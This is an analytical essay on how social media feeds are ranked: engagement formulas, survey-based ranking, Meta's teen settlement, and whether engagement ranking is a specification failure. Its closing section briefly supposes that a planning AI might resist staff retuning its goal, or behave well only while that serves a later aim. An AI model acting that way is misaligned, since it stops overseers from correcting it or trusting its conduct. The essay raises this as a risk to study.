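In January 2018 Facebook began to favor what it called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg said that passively watching videos did little for people and that interacting with friends and family was better for their well-being. The company also had a business reason, according to internal documents that *The Wall Street Journal* reported on in 2021. Staff were worried that people were posting and commenting less.

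Under the new objective, according to the *Journal*, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how close the two people were. Insulting comments earned as many points as congratulatory ones. Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation and toxic posts were especially common among reshares, and some European political parties told the company that they were posting more attacks because attacks now spread further. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Iyer, who used to work at Meta, said many publishers had complained that Facebook's incentives led them to publish things they weren't proud of.

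Users seem to have gained very little. In a 2018 test that Cunningham and colleagues cite, MSI ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5 percent. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between people with the new ranking and people Facebook had kept off it for six months.

Facebook undid parts of the formula over the next few years. *The Washington Post* reported in 2021 that an angry reaction had originally counted as much as five likes. Facebook cut this to four in 2018, and in 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxicity. In April 2020 it lowered every emoji reaction to 1.5 likes, and that September it lowered the angry reaction to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before,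 so the weight on anger had apparently done harm for three years without making users more active.

In 2021 Facebook went further and stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop said they also modified their ranking for political and health content.

Another Facebook experiment shows why such corrections can be slow. The company applied fewer penalties to clickbait and other low-quality posts in the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4 percent more posts than everyone else and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Iyer told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade colleagues that something bad for their current numbers will pay off in two years.

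### Pinterest: what people save

Pinterest, where people collect images of things they might make, buy or wear, says it ranks by "inspired actions" such as saving a picture, not by views alone. Pinterest's *A more positive internet* (2023) argues that ranking by views is like showing people more car crashes because they looked at one.

Saving is still a form of engagement, though it takes more thought than a glance. Staff at the 2024 workshop said that deliberate actions such as bookmarking tend to matter more for long-term retention, so a company that cared only about retention might well have made the same change. In the spring of 2025 Pinterest went further and trained its ranking to favor pictures that people would save and later revisit. It tested this for two months on about 12 million users, with a comparison group of similar size. *Save, Revisit, Retain* reports that clicks on previously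 saved pictures rose by 0.95 to 1.42 percent.

Pinterest also uses in-app surveys and independent assessments of content, according to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*. The company warns that removing clickbait can make a platform's numbers look worse at first, which Social Media Today thinks many listed companies would struggle to accept. As evidence of benefit, Pinterest cites a study it ran with the University of California, Berkeley, in which ten minutes a day with inspiring content on Pinterest protected young people against rising burnout and stress. The study is evidence about inspiring content, which Pinterest says could come from anywhere, and doesn't show the effect of ranking by saves.

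### How a survey gets into the ranking

Very few people answer surveys. At the Chinese video company Kuaishou, about 0.5 percent of video views come with a question, and users respond to fewer than 2 percent of those questions, according to Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*. At most one view in 10,000 therefore produces an answer (0.005 × 0.02). A platform can't rank a feed directly from so few answers, so it predicts the missing ones:

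1. It shows a question after a random sample of videos.
2. It may give extra weight to answers from the kinds of users who rarely respond.
3. It trains a model to predict the answers from information it has about every user and video, including the main model's predictions of likes, watch time and so on.
4. It adds the predicted answer to the value formula, or uses it to move videos up or down.

Jonathan Stray, one of the workshop's organizers, told Hendrix that guessing people's survey answers "sounds ridiculous" but is no different from guessing whether they will click.

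A team at Meta published one version of the last step. In Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Retentive Relevance*, *p* is the predicted chance of a positive answer, and the system adjusts each video's ordinary score like this:

- If *p* is above 0.76, add a fixed bonus α.
- If *p* is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − *p*).
- Otherwise, leave the score alone.

With illustrative values of α = 0.05 and β = 0.5, a video's score rises from 0.40 to 0.45 if *p* is 0.80 and falls from 0.40 to 0.30 if *p* is 0.18. The team chose the cutoffs so that the model would be correct for 80 percent of the videos it promoted and 60 percent of those it demoted.

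Because these models rely heavily on existing predictions of engagement, much of what they do is re-weight those predictions. Suppose people who finish a certain kind of video without liking it tend to say in surveys that it didn't interest them. The survey model then learns to give watch time less weight for such videos. Under the older approach, staff chose that weight themselves.

One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's actual answers. A correlation that low is nearly useless for guessing what one person thinks of one video, but it can still improve a feed. If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, the actual answers for the 1 percent of videos with the highest predictions would average about 0.5 standard deviations above the overall mean (0.2 × 2.7).

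### What the surveys changed

The largest reported gains come from Facebook Reels. In January 2026 Meta described a system that shows a random sample of viewers the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and Meta converts the answers to yes or no before training its model.

Meta compared this model with the rules of thumb it had used before to infer people's interests. The new model labeled 71.5 percent of videos correctly, compared with 59.5 percent for the old rules. *Precision*, the share of videos labeled as matching someone's interests that the person agreed did match, rose from 48.3 to 63.2 percent. *Recall*, the share of true matches that the system found, rose from 45.4 to 66.1 percent.

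These figures make the old rules look worse than Meta's description suggests. Together, they imply that about 39 percent of the videos in the comparison matched the viewer's interests. Labeling videos at random would therefore have given a precision of about 39 percent, not far below that of the old rules. Labeling every video "no match" would have been right about 61 percent of the time, slightly more often than the old rules were. The new model clearly beats both of these methods, but more than a third of the videos it labels as matches don't match the viewer's interests.

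Meta tested the system on more than 10 million users. High ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent. If the increase in high ratings is relative and 39 in every 100 ratings were high before, about 41 were high afterwards. The feed also showed more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones. Meta says each use of the model raised its main retention measure but gives no figure.

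Bakhshi and colleagues looked for a question that would predict whether users return to the app. They asked users how likely they were to come back for more posts like the one they had just seen, and collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. For comparison, they asked other users how well a video matched their interests or whether it was worth their time.

A model with detailed records of users' activity could predict with 78.0 percent accuracy whether they would return the next day. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83.0 percent. Adding the answer about interests gave 78.2 percent and the one about time 78.0 percent, and neither improvement was significant. The result for interests is somewhat at odds with that of the Reels system, which ranks by interest match and reportedly raised retention. Both results could be right, since one answer may be a weak predictor of whether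 a person will return even if hundreds of better-matched videos would bring more people back.

Kuaishou asks users, "Are you satisfied with this video?" Li and colleagues train a small separate part of the model on the answers, so that the far more plentiful data on clicks and watch time doesn't outweigh them. They then train the main ranker to favor videos that people said they were satisfied with, using a method that developers also use to train language models on human preferences. They tested this for a week in two parts of the service.

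| System | Users' reactions | Engagement | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Facebook Reels | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | Total engagement +5.2% | Higher, no figure given |
| Bakhshi and colleagues | "Not interested" −2.6%, reported content −1.36% | Like rate +0.17% | Sessions per user +0.03% |
| Li and colleagues | "Satisfied" +0.93% and +0.53% | Watch time +0.56% and +0.46% | Seven-day measure +0.04% in both |

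Every system improved users' reactions, engagement and retention together. The gains were tiny except on Reels. With 0.03 percent more sessions, someone who opens an app ten times a day would open it one extra time in about eleven months. Meta's 5.2 percent is so much larger that "total engagement", which Meta doesn't define, may mean something different there.

When Cunningham and colleagues wrote in February 2024, five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using surveys in this way. Several said that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention, but the researchers knew of no clear public evidence of this. These tests provide some initial evidence, but the one at Kuaishou lasted 7 days and the one by Bakhshi's team lasted 14. Results of the YouTube and Facebook experiments on low-quality content changed direction after months or years, so results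 from a week or two may not last.

Kuaishou has also tried leaving survey answers out of training. In July 2026, several of the same researchers published *Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that learns only from behavior. The system puts extra emphasis on videos with conflicting signals, such as one that people watch for a long time but rarely like. Shao and colleagues call users' true satisfaction unobservable and use questionnaires only to check the system's results, which they say match the survey answers better than those of earlier systems did. This is convenient, and it also keeps the questionnaires more useful as a check, because a rise in survey answers is weaker evidence that users are better off once a company has trained its ranker to produce good answers.

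### Would a platform give up retention?

A company that adds survey responses to its ranking system may have decided to care about its users' satisfaction, or it may have found a better way to predict who will come back. These explanations are hard to tell apart when satisfaction and retention rise together, so the informative cases are those where raising one lowers the other.

In 2020, Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and found that the posts with the widest reach were more often bad. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) report in *Roiled by election, Facebook struggles to balance civility and growth* that a team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world and demoted them. Objectionable content became less visible. According to an internal summary, "the results were good except that it led to a decrease in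 sessions," meaning that people opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker demotion, which left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce sessions, and Facebook approved that version.

This is fairly direct evidence that retention had priority. But Facebook kept part of the change, and some users may want to see posts that they consider "bad for the world".

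There are a few counterexamples. In January 2018 Zuckerberg told investors that showing fewer viral videos had cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day, roughly 5 percent. Facebook gave up a lot of engagement, but he also argued that the change would make the business stronger in the long run. The 2021 change to political posts came after users had told Facebook they didn't want politics and fighting to take over their feeds. Facebook may have given up some engagement to follow users' stated wishes, but it also had its own reasons to want less political content.

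Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, presents Pinterest as a company that put users first. In 2023 it made the accounts of users under 16 private, and its shares fell 26 percent in three weeks. It also issued a disappointing revenue forecast in that period, so the new policy may explain only part of the fall. By June 2025 Generation Z made up more than 40 percent of Pinterest's users and was its fastest-growing group, as Marioni reported in *The decision that tanked Pinterest’s stock helped make it a Gen Z winner* (2025). However, the policy changed a privacy setting, not the ranking, and Ready defends it as good for business.

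None of these cases shows a company keeping a ranking change that its users asked for after finding that it permanently lowered retention. Such cases may exist, but companies have little reason to publish them. They also have little reason to publish tests in which they dropped a change that raised satisfaction but lowered retention, so the joint gains in the table may make satisfaction and retention look more compatible than they are.

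Bakhshi's team openly designed its question to predict return visits and judged it by whether it did. In the preprint's abstract, the team criticized engagement signals for failing to capture "long-term user satisfaction and retention". In the version published in May, *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the criticism is that they fail to capture whether a recommendation "supports future return to the platform", and the sentence no longer mentions satisfaction. The new wording describes what the team measured more accurately. A user who feels unable to stay away from an app could truthfully answer "very likely" to the team's question.

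### What the answers miss

People who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. Suppose half of all viewers are satisfied, and that 3 percent of satisfied viewers answer the survey but only 1 percent of dissatisfied ones do. Then 75 percent of respondents will be satisfied. Bakhshi's team adjusted for differences in age, region, activity and time on the platform. This can correct only the bias those traits explain, so some will remain if satisfied and dissatisfied people with the same traits respond at different rates. The error matters most for ranking when it varies by type of video, because the model will then rank some types higher than viewers' satisfaction justifies.

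The timing of the question also affects who gets asked. Kuaishou waits until someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so people who swipe away immediately have no chance to say why. Bakhshi's team asked about skipped videos as well, but neither can ask people who have already quit.

The company can influence the result a lot through its choice of wording. Workshop participants said that "Does this post make you angry?" often gets different answers from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" They also said that a platform can try out wordings until it finds "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention". Facebook had a motive for doing this. According to Cunningham, engineers on its News Feed in 2020 had instructions to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality" and to speak only of what users prefer. With the right question, the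 company could present a demotion it wanted for its own reasons as something users had asked for.

Another weakness of interest match is that people can be interested in things that are bad for them. Someone with an eating disorder may truthfully say that a diet video matches their interests "a great deal". Questions about single videos also can't detect a session that went on too long. In Kleinberg and colleagues' example, a guest might rate every potato chip highly and still wish the host would take the bowl away. Bakhshi's team acknowledges that its measure misses the rest of the session. A platform could ask about the whole visit instead, as YouTube has done in some surveys, but then it gets only one answer for dozens or hundreds of videos.

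Getting better answers from users about videos also hasn't measurably improved their lives. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, too little for most experiments to detect. Platforms have had more success with narrow aims, such as protecting teenagers from unwanted contact by strangers. YouTube's researchers also described a change in 2021 that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5 percent of users most exposed to it.

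### Letting users adjust the ranking

A platform can also let people tell it what they want to see, through buttons such as "see less like this", lists of muted words, or a switch to a chronological feed. This avoids some of the problems with surveys, since users can give feedback whenever they like. But on most platforms, only a few percent of users use any such control other than following accounts. Stray put the figure at 1 or 2 percent in his interview with Hendrix.

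Low use of controls doesn't prove that people are happy with what they get. An internal Meta document from 2021, made public in a lawsuit, compared two ways of offering Instagram users a feed without like counts. When the setting was off by default, 0.72 percent of users turned it on, but when it was on by default, 35 percent left it on. Many people evidently accept whatever the default is, so the company's choice of default matters far more than the existence of the control. One platform at the workshop also reported that making controls easier to find could increase their use as much as tenfold.

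Even rarely used controls can improve the feed for everyone. Negative reactions on Facebook are only about 0.5 percent as common as positive ones, but the company used signals such as clicks on the small "x" beside a post to predict which posts people would dislike, and ranked posts accordingly. This raised ratings of whether posts were worth people's time by 3.3 percent and reduced the spread of inflammatory viral posts by 8 to 10 percent. These effects are larger than those of most of the survey systems, and collecting the signal takes almost no effort.

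Some users misuse the same buttons by coordinating to report or hide posts so that fewer people see views they oppose. Platforms therefore limit how much these signals count or give less weight to users who seem to abuse them.

Language models could make controls more flexible by letting people type requests such as "fewer videos about trains". Participants in the 2024 workshop liked the idea but doubted that people who rarely press a button would write whole sentences. Pinterest's technology chief, Matt Madrigal, describes the company's new AI tools for users as a move from "addictive to additive" in Fast Company Middle East's *Pinterest bets on ‘additive AI’ as it reimagines personalization*.

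The same problem affects the term of Meta's settlement with the states that lets teenagers choose an unpersonalized feed. When Twitter let all its users opt out of its ranked feed, between 1 and 10 percent did, according to research from 2022. Unless the unpersonalized feed is the default, most teenagers will probably keep the ranked one.

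## Is this a specification failure, and whose?

A ranking formula can be a specification failure only for someone whose goal it was meant to represent. If the call center manager in the earlier example had wanted only a high call count, the pay scheme would have worked, however badly the customers fared. A feed affects the company, its users and the public, and the same formula can fail one of them while working well for another.

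### The company

Judging by its accounts, Meta's objective seems to be working. Besides the rise in revenue, Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports about 100 million more daily users in September than a year earlier. Even if users trust Meta less after years of scandal, they still use its apps. But this growth doesn't show that engagement was the best objective, because Meta might have grown faster with a different one.

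Cunningham's retention formula suggests how large such a hidden loss could be. In the earlier example with invented values, a post's predicted engagement had a correlation of 0.3 with its effect on retention, while the best mix of engagement and quality had a correlation of 0.40. If everything follows a bell curve, the gain from ranking is proportional to this correlation, so a company that ignored quality would get only 75 percent of the extra retention available to it. It would still do much better than with an unranked feed, and it might never notice the loss.

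Facebook may also have lost some of the people who made its best posts. According to leaked internal analyses from 2019, "troll farms" ran a substantial share of Facebook's top pages and groups, mainly by copying posts that had already drawn a lot of engagement. In Cunningham's view, letting copies spread alienated people who made original posts, and they took their work to Instagram, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok. Facebook tried to win them back by paying them, but this often backfired by attracting people who posted for the money. He admits he is speaking loosely, and Instagram belongs to the same company as Facebook. Still, an ordinary A/B test would miss a loss like this because both groups of users see posts from the same creators.

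The legal costs are easier to count. Meta's settlement with the states over teenagers led to a charge of $9.89 billion in the third quarter of 2026. According to Xinhua's figures, the charge turned what would have been a rise of about 11 percent in operating income into a fall of 37 percent. But the most Meta could owe under the main agreement, $17.1 billion, is about one month of its 2025 revenue, which Ortutay puts at $201 billion.

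Suppose the features that the states complained about raised Meta's revenue by 1 percent. At the 2025 level, they would bring in $17.1 billion over eight and a half years. If teenagers account for only 5 percent of revenue, the features would have to raise revenue from teenagers by 20 percent, which is a lot but not absurd. What Meta has to pay may also grow, because individual lawsuits continue. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled with one teenage plaintiff in the middle of a trial in October. So far, though, the damages don't show that Meta chose the wrong objective from its own point of view.

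### The users

If the company never meant its formula to represent what users value, a feed that wastes their time treats them badly but isn't a specification failure. Users may be in the position of someone who overpays for a house, where the seller's estate agent has not failed as an agent by getting a high price.

Companies often justify ranking rules by saying that users want them, and Facebook presented its 2018 formula as better for people's well-being. Cunningham gives the example of Jigsaw, a Google group whose influential definition of a "toxic" comment includes being likely to make people leave a discussion. Under this definition, a company that removes rude comments can always say it is doing so for the people who would have read them. If such statements are sincere, users are principals too, and the company can fail them by choosing a poor proxy.

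By that standard there is some failure, mostly of two kinds. Twitter's ranking showed users political posts that they wanted less than the ones it left out. People who could set their own limits on several apps also cut their use by 16 percent, so they had been using them for longer than they thought wise. Nobody knows how much of that extra time was due to ranking. For most other posts, users seem to value a ranked feed about as much as a chronological one, or slightly more.

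### The public

Someone who has never had an account may still have neighbors whose feeds make them angrier, or read a newspaper that writes its headlines for Facebook. Nobody who sets the weights acts on this person's behalf. Economists call this an *externality*, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction, like smoke from a factory.

Serving users perfectly wouldn't remove the harm to other people. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what each reader said they wanted, attacks on the other political side stayed about as common. The ranking used only the readers' preferences, so the people under attack had no say in it.

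Lawmakers can make the company pay for such effects. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, said the EU's Digital Services Act makes platforms responsible for their effects on users. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok could face a fine of up to 6 percent of the global turnover of its parent company, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped for a turnover of as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion. *EU* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Facebook and Instagram face fines of up to $12 billion unless Meta disables autoplay and infinite scroll. Both cases rest on preliminary findings. So does a third case, against TikTok's recommender for its "rabbit hole effect", which the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*.

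If fines of this size became likely, a formula that ignored these harms would be bad for the company too. The same formula could then have been well specified in 2015 and misspecified in 2026, even if its effects on people had not changed.

### Three readings, as their supporters put them

Vendrov and Nixon make the fullest case that the objective is wrong. They say that clicks, time spent and daily users are easy to improve but "only weakly correlated with what users care about", and that thousands of engineers and a significant share of the world's computing power go into raising them. Stuart Russell also blames the objective. He argues that an algorithm told to maximize clicks will do so by any means it finds, including ones nobody intended.

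On this view, companies would welcome something better. Vendrov and Nixon compare the situation to image recognition. Google didn't invent or fund AlexNet, the neural network that popularized the modern approach, but it invested heavily after the breakthrough. They thought aligned recommenders were similarly inevitable, and that 10 to 30 researchers working for three to five years could make them arrive about three years sooner. Their prediction has proved partly right, since most of the large platforms at the 2024 workshop had added surveys to their ranking. But the published tests all reported higher retention, so they can't show that the companies wanted user satisfaction for its own sake.

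Supporters of the second reading think the objective does what its owner wants. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, said after the settlement that Instagram and Facebook were "optimized for maximum engagement and profitability" and that nobody had designed them with health or safety in mind. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, blamed "intentional design choices", including default algorithms that keep children from leaving. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes both. The California Attorney General alleged that Meta had made design decisions that drove excessive use and had lied to the public about safety. The settlement left this allegation untested, but if it is true, Meta knew what the objective produced and kept it, which people don't do when a system optimizes for something they didn't intend.

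This reading fits the view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that its risks come mainly from how organizations deploy it. On this view, a feed that keeps people up at night is a familiar kind of problem, closer to cigarettes or slot machines than to an AI that disobeys its operators. In a 2023 essay, Narayanan wrote that feeds built on people's recorded behavior "cater to our basest impulses" and weaken institutions by undermining their standards of quality. Cunningham, who cites the essay, found its technical part excellent but some of its arguments about harm hard to follow.

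Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that anyone had shown a harm to explain. His comment led Vendrov and Nixon to concede that their evidence was weak. He went through the four sources they had linked to. Two were news articles, which he ignored on principle. The third was about what users believe about Facebook's algorithm and had no visible connection to damaged relationships. The fourth linked phones to reduced cognitive capacity, but Shah asked why recommenders should be blamed when the cause could just as easily be email. He added that he wasn't convinced there was no problem either.

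Shah also asked why outsiders should expect to do better than the people who work at these companies. He could see why they might if a company's incentives differed from what was good for the world, but not otherwise. This is a problem for the first reading, because if a bad objective makes a platform lose users, thousands of well-paid employees already have good reason to find and fix it. Anyone defending that reading has to argue that the fault is hard to find or that the company is bad at fixing it.

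Most of the experiments on feeds came after this exchange, and their findings on average effects have largely supported Shah's caution. They have also found harms that are small on average but real, such as hostile posts making people feel colder toward the other party, so the third reading fits some complaints better than others.

### Telling the readings apart

Once there is reason to think that a feed did some harm, three questions help to classify it:

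1. Would the owner have chosen another objective with full knowledge of what this one would do?
2. Did the owner fix the fault after learning of it?
3. Did the fix cost the owner money?

If a company would have chosen differently, fixed the fault promptly and did better afterwards, it had misspecified its objective. If it would have made the same choice, left the fault alone until someone forced it to act, and expected to lose money by fixing it, its interests conflicted with those of the people affected. A company that willingly accepts a loss to fix a fault still suggests a specification failure, because it wanted something besides money that its formula had left out.

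None of the three questions is decisive alone. A company can fix a fault because a newspaper found it, or fail to fix one because two departments disagreed. The table applies the questions to three common complaints about feeds.

| | Clickbait | Outrage | Teenagers' overuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another objective with full knowledge? | Yes | For some weights, yes | Doubtful, before the lawsuits |
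| Fixed once known? | Mostly, but slowly | Partly | Very little until the states sued |
| Cost of the fix | Usually none in the long run | None for some fixes, fewer visits for others | Probably less time on the apps |
| Closest reading | Specification failure | A mixture | Conflict of interest, with the size of the harm in dispute |

*Clickbait.* Here the company's own experiments show the error, and nobody needs an opinion about what users ought to want. Cunningham sets out the reasoning. Let ρₑ and ρ_q again be the covariances of engagement and quality with retention, and γ that of engagement with quality. If adding a little weight on quality raises retention above what engagement alone achieves, then

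ρ_q − γρₑ > 0

which means that the formula that is best for retention gives quality a positive weight. Ranking by engagement alone gave it none. Facebook's demotions of clickbait mostly did raise retention in the long run, and so did YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time in 2012.

Even after Facebook found a better objective, it still promoted a good deal of what it said it didn't want. From early 2021, Facebook published lists of its most-viewed posts, and the Integrity Institute found that 60 to 80 percent of them failed basic checks each quarter, for example because the account was anonymous or had copied the post from someone else.

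In the same kind of experiment, however, demoting hostile and offensive posts often lowers retention, so a company that cared only about retention would have no reason to do it. Platforms demote them anyway, partly from a sense of duty and partly because of outside pressure.

Facebook's record includes a specification failure and what looks like a conflict of interest. The specification failure was the weight it gave to angry reactions, which had benefited nobody, since activity did not fall when Facebook dropped it. The apparent conflict of interest arose when Facebook demoted posts that users called bad for the world. Visits fell, and the company compromised on a weaker demotion.

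According to Cunningham, platforms want to get rid of hate speech and misinformation without being seen to judge it, so they often demote posts with a pattern of sharing that tends to go with such material. He finds this odd, since it would be more efficient to use the pattern as one clue in a classifier that looks for the hate speech itself. But a rule about sharing is easier to defend in public than a rule about politics. In such cases the company picks the less accurate proxy on purpose, so better research on measurement wouldn't help much.

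Meta responded late to teenagers' overuse. Meta (2026) says it introduced Teen Accounts, with automatic protections, in 2024, a year after the states sued. In October 2025 Meta (2025) warned investors that trials over young people "may ultimately result in a material loss", but strict default time limits came only with the settlement.

The terms of the settlement suggest Meta expects the limits to hurt its business. The stricter one-hour limit and about $5 billion of the payment depend on its rivals accepting similar restrictions. If Meta thought shorter visits would make teenagers more loyal, it could have introduced the one-hour limit alone and gained an advantage over its rivals. Meta says restricted teenagers move to another app, so a limit on one app protects nobody. That may be true, but it also means Meta would lose the time those teenagers spend on its apps. The settlement doesn't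 address infinite scroll, which will stay.

It is harder to say what Meta would have done with full knowledge. If it had known only about the harm, it would probably have made much the same choices, because it changed little despite internal warnings. If it had also known about the $17 billion, it might have introduced mild limits years earlier to avoid the lawsuits. That would have been a change of objective, caused by the states' power to sue.

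Those who think the harm is overstated can also explain the settlement. The states sought around $200 billion, according to the Associated Press (2026). A company that saw a 9 percent chance of having to pay the full amount would face an expected loss of $18 billion, and could sensibly pay $17.1 billion to end the trial even if it thought the case was weak. Meta denied the allegations.

The limits may provide better evidence on the third question, because an independent auditor will have access to Meta's data. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Outsiders may never learn how much time the limits saved or what they cost.

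### Does slowness count as failure?

Facebook knew about clickbait and copied posts for years before it got them under any control. Cunningham gives two reasons for delays like this. Predicting engagement is a well-defined problem that engineers know how to solve and check, while judging quality is open-ended and hard to validate. Some engineers also believed that people show what they want by what they engage with, so overriding those choices would be paternalistic.

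His other reason is political. In 2016 critics attacked Facebook for using human judgment to decide which topics were "trending". Facebook then shut down many projects that relied on human judgment and replaced them with automatic systems.

Delay for the first reason is a specification failure in the full sense, because the company wanted something it couldn't write down and kept optimizing what it could measure. A later correction doesn't undo this, since a user who left in the second year may not return when the formula improves in the fourth.

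Delay for the second reason is different, because the company knew that its formula left something out and decided that looking neutral mattered more. That decision may have been bad even for Facebook, but a perfect measure of quality would not have changed it. The engineers who talked about paternalism are a borderline case. If they sincerely believed that clicks were what users wanted, they were mistaken about the goal, but if they held that belief mainly because it saved them trouble, the company's interests were partly responsible.

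How quickly a company acts on a problem also depends on whom the problem harms. Clickbait eventually drives users away, so staff who look at long-run results will see a problem. The extra weight on angry reactions did not drive users away, and it lasted three years. It could last that long without anyone defending it because no metric the company cared about got worse.

### Which preference should the objective specify?

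All of this assumes that users want something definite. A commenter who works on Netflix's recommender told Vendrov and Nixon that, despite the job, they didn't know what it would mean for a recommender to be aligned. People say they want uplifting documentaries but then watch reality shows about crime. If Netflix recommended what people say they want and more of them cancelled, the commenter asked, would that mean their true preference was not to have Netflix?

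The commenter also argued that Netflix has a good incentive because it earns money from subscriptions, not viewing time, so it serves people badly only if they spend their own money badly. This is a reasonable defense of Netflix, but it doesn't extend to free feeds that sell advertising. Their users don't decide each month whether the service is worth the price, and many college students kept using TikTok and Instagram even though they would have paid for everyone on campus to leave.

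Asking people to reflect has problems too. Shah imagined a scenario in which a recommender trained on people's considered judgments removes all the "unvirtuous fun" and people stop using it. He thought this would probably be a loss, since most people he knew who weren't obsessed with productivity seemed to like these services or feel neutral about them.

The objection is right that no single ranking of posts is the user's true one, but a formula can be wrong for a user if another would do better on every reasonable measure. Formulas that promote clickbait are wrong in this way. Users are disappointed when they open clickbait, regret it later, and come back less in the long run, so it makes no difference which of these counts as the real preference. Another commenter proposed an even lower standard, that users should be better off with the recommender than without it. The commenter doubted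 that YouTube met this standard for them, and had been trying to turn off its recommendations because they kept the commenter watching longer than they wanted.

When the measures disagree, as with the documentaries and the crime shows, the facts about the user don't determine what the formula should do, so someone has to choose. Vendrov and Nixon would let users choose. Once a month, the service would show people how they had divided their time between topics such as politics, sport and education, let them set the division they would like, and steer its recommendations toward it. The Netflix employee was doubtful, because few Netflix users even rate what they watch and most don't want to do work on an app that takes up a tiny part of their day. The company would still be choosing for everyone who ignored the monthly summary.

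## How much does the case tell us about stronger optimizers?

People draw opposite lessons about advanced AI from social media feeds. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, calls them "an example of misaligned AI" in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He thinks the algorithms keep people scrolling by exploiting something in the brain that overrides their long-term preferences. On this view, a program that only sorts posts found and exploited the gap between what billions of people click on and what they value, and a system that can plan would find more such gaps and exploit each one further.

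The same history can also be read more hopefully. Users, journalists and the companies' own staff noticed the gap, its average effects were modest where researchers could measure them, and companies revised their formulas. If one of the world's most widely used optimizers goes wrong in this way, people may be able to notice and fix the failures of stronger ones too.

Which lesson is better depends partly on why feeds didn't do more harm, and on whether the same reasons would apply to a system that makes plans and acts on them.

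### A concession and the disagreement behind it

Vendrov and Nixon's note conceding that their evidence of concrete harms was weak came out of a longer exchange with Rohin Shah. In the comments under the essay, one of the two wrote that they had come around to Shah's view over the previous year and should have labeled their uncertainty better. The same writer still thought recommenders were worth working on, and that opening them to outside researchers, for example, would probably help even if feeds had no particular problem. Shah doubted this too. He suggested that if people could ask a feed for things in plain language, they might use it to find evidence that their opponents were terrible, which would increase polarization.

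The author called their next point of disagreement "the real crux". Shah had written elsewhere that the core of the alignment problem is a system that acts deliberately and makes plans in new situations, and that recommenders don't do this. The author answered that some recommenders learn by reinforcement, can carry out complex new sequences of actions, and face new situations all the time. Shah asked how anyone knew that. He thought most such systems repeat what worked in the past, with possible exceptions among the largest game-playing programs, such as AlphaZero.

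On the published evidence, Shah is closer to the truth about feeds. Kuaishou's long-horizon system raised watch time only slightly, which doesn't look like the work of a skilled planner. Feeds are fairly good evidence about what happens when a system optimizes a poor proxy, but because they seem to do so little planning, neither side can learn much from them about systems that make their own plans.

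### What may have limited the harm

A ranker can only reorder what people have already posted, and selecting from a larger pool brings diminishing returns. In the bad case of the value-and-temptation model, going from 1,000 posts to a million increased the user's loss only from 0.40 to 0.60 standard deviations. A system that writes its own posts doesn't have this limit. If it could write a post 20 standard deviations more engaging than average, the user's loss would be about 2.5 standard deviations, assuming the linear relationship between engagement and loss held that far out, which nobody knows.

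Most rankers also look only a short way ahead, so they gain nothing by giving up clicks now to make people more eager to click later. A system that plans lacks this protection by definition. Its good behavior would also be weaker evidence, since it might behave well only while that served a later aim. Vendrov and Nixon had a similar worry that if feeds became helpful and trustworthy, people might hand over more decisions to AI, and the methods that had worked on feeds might then fail on more capable systems.

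Staff often retune rankers, and a ranker can't stop them. A system that pursues a goal over months might have a reason to prevent such changes, because it would no longer achieve that goal if it were given a new one. We can't learn from feeds whether this would happen. Retuning also works best when each day of error does little damage and people can reverse it. Facebook could leave a bad weight on angry reactions for three years and then set it to zero. If an AI system transfers a company's money to the wrong account or deletes its records, correcting the system's objective a week later won't recover the money or the records.

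Fixes can have side effects. In June 2016 Facebook changed its ranking to favor posts from friends and family over posts from publishers. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) uses a statistical forecast to estimate that the volume of political posts in the first year was 4.2 percent higher than it would have been without the change. The forecast may not have fully accounted for the presidential election that year.

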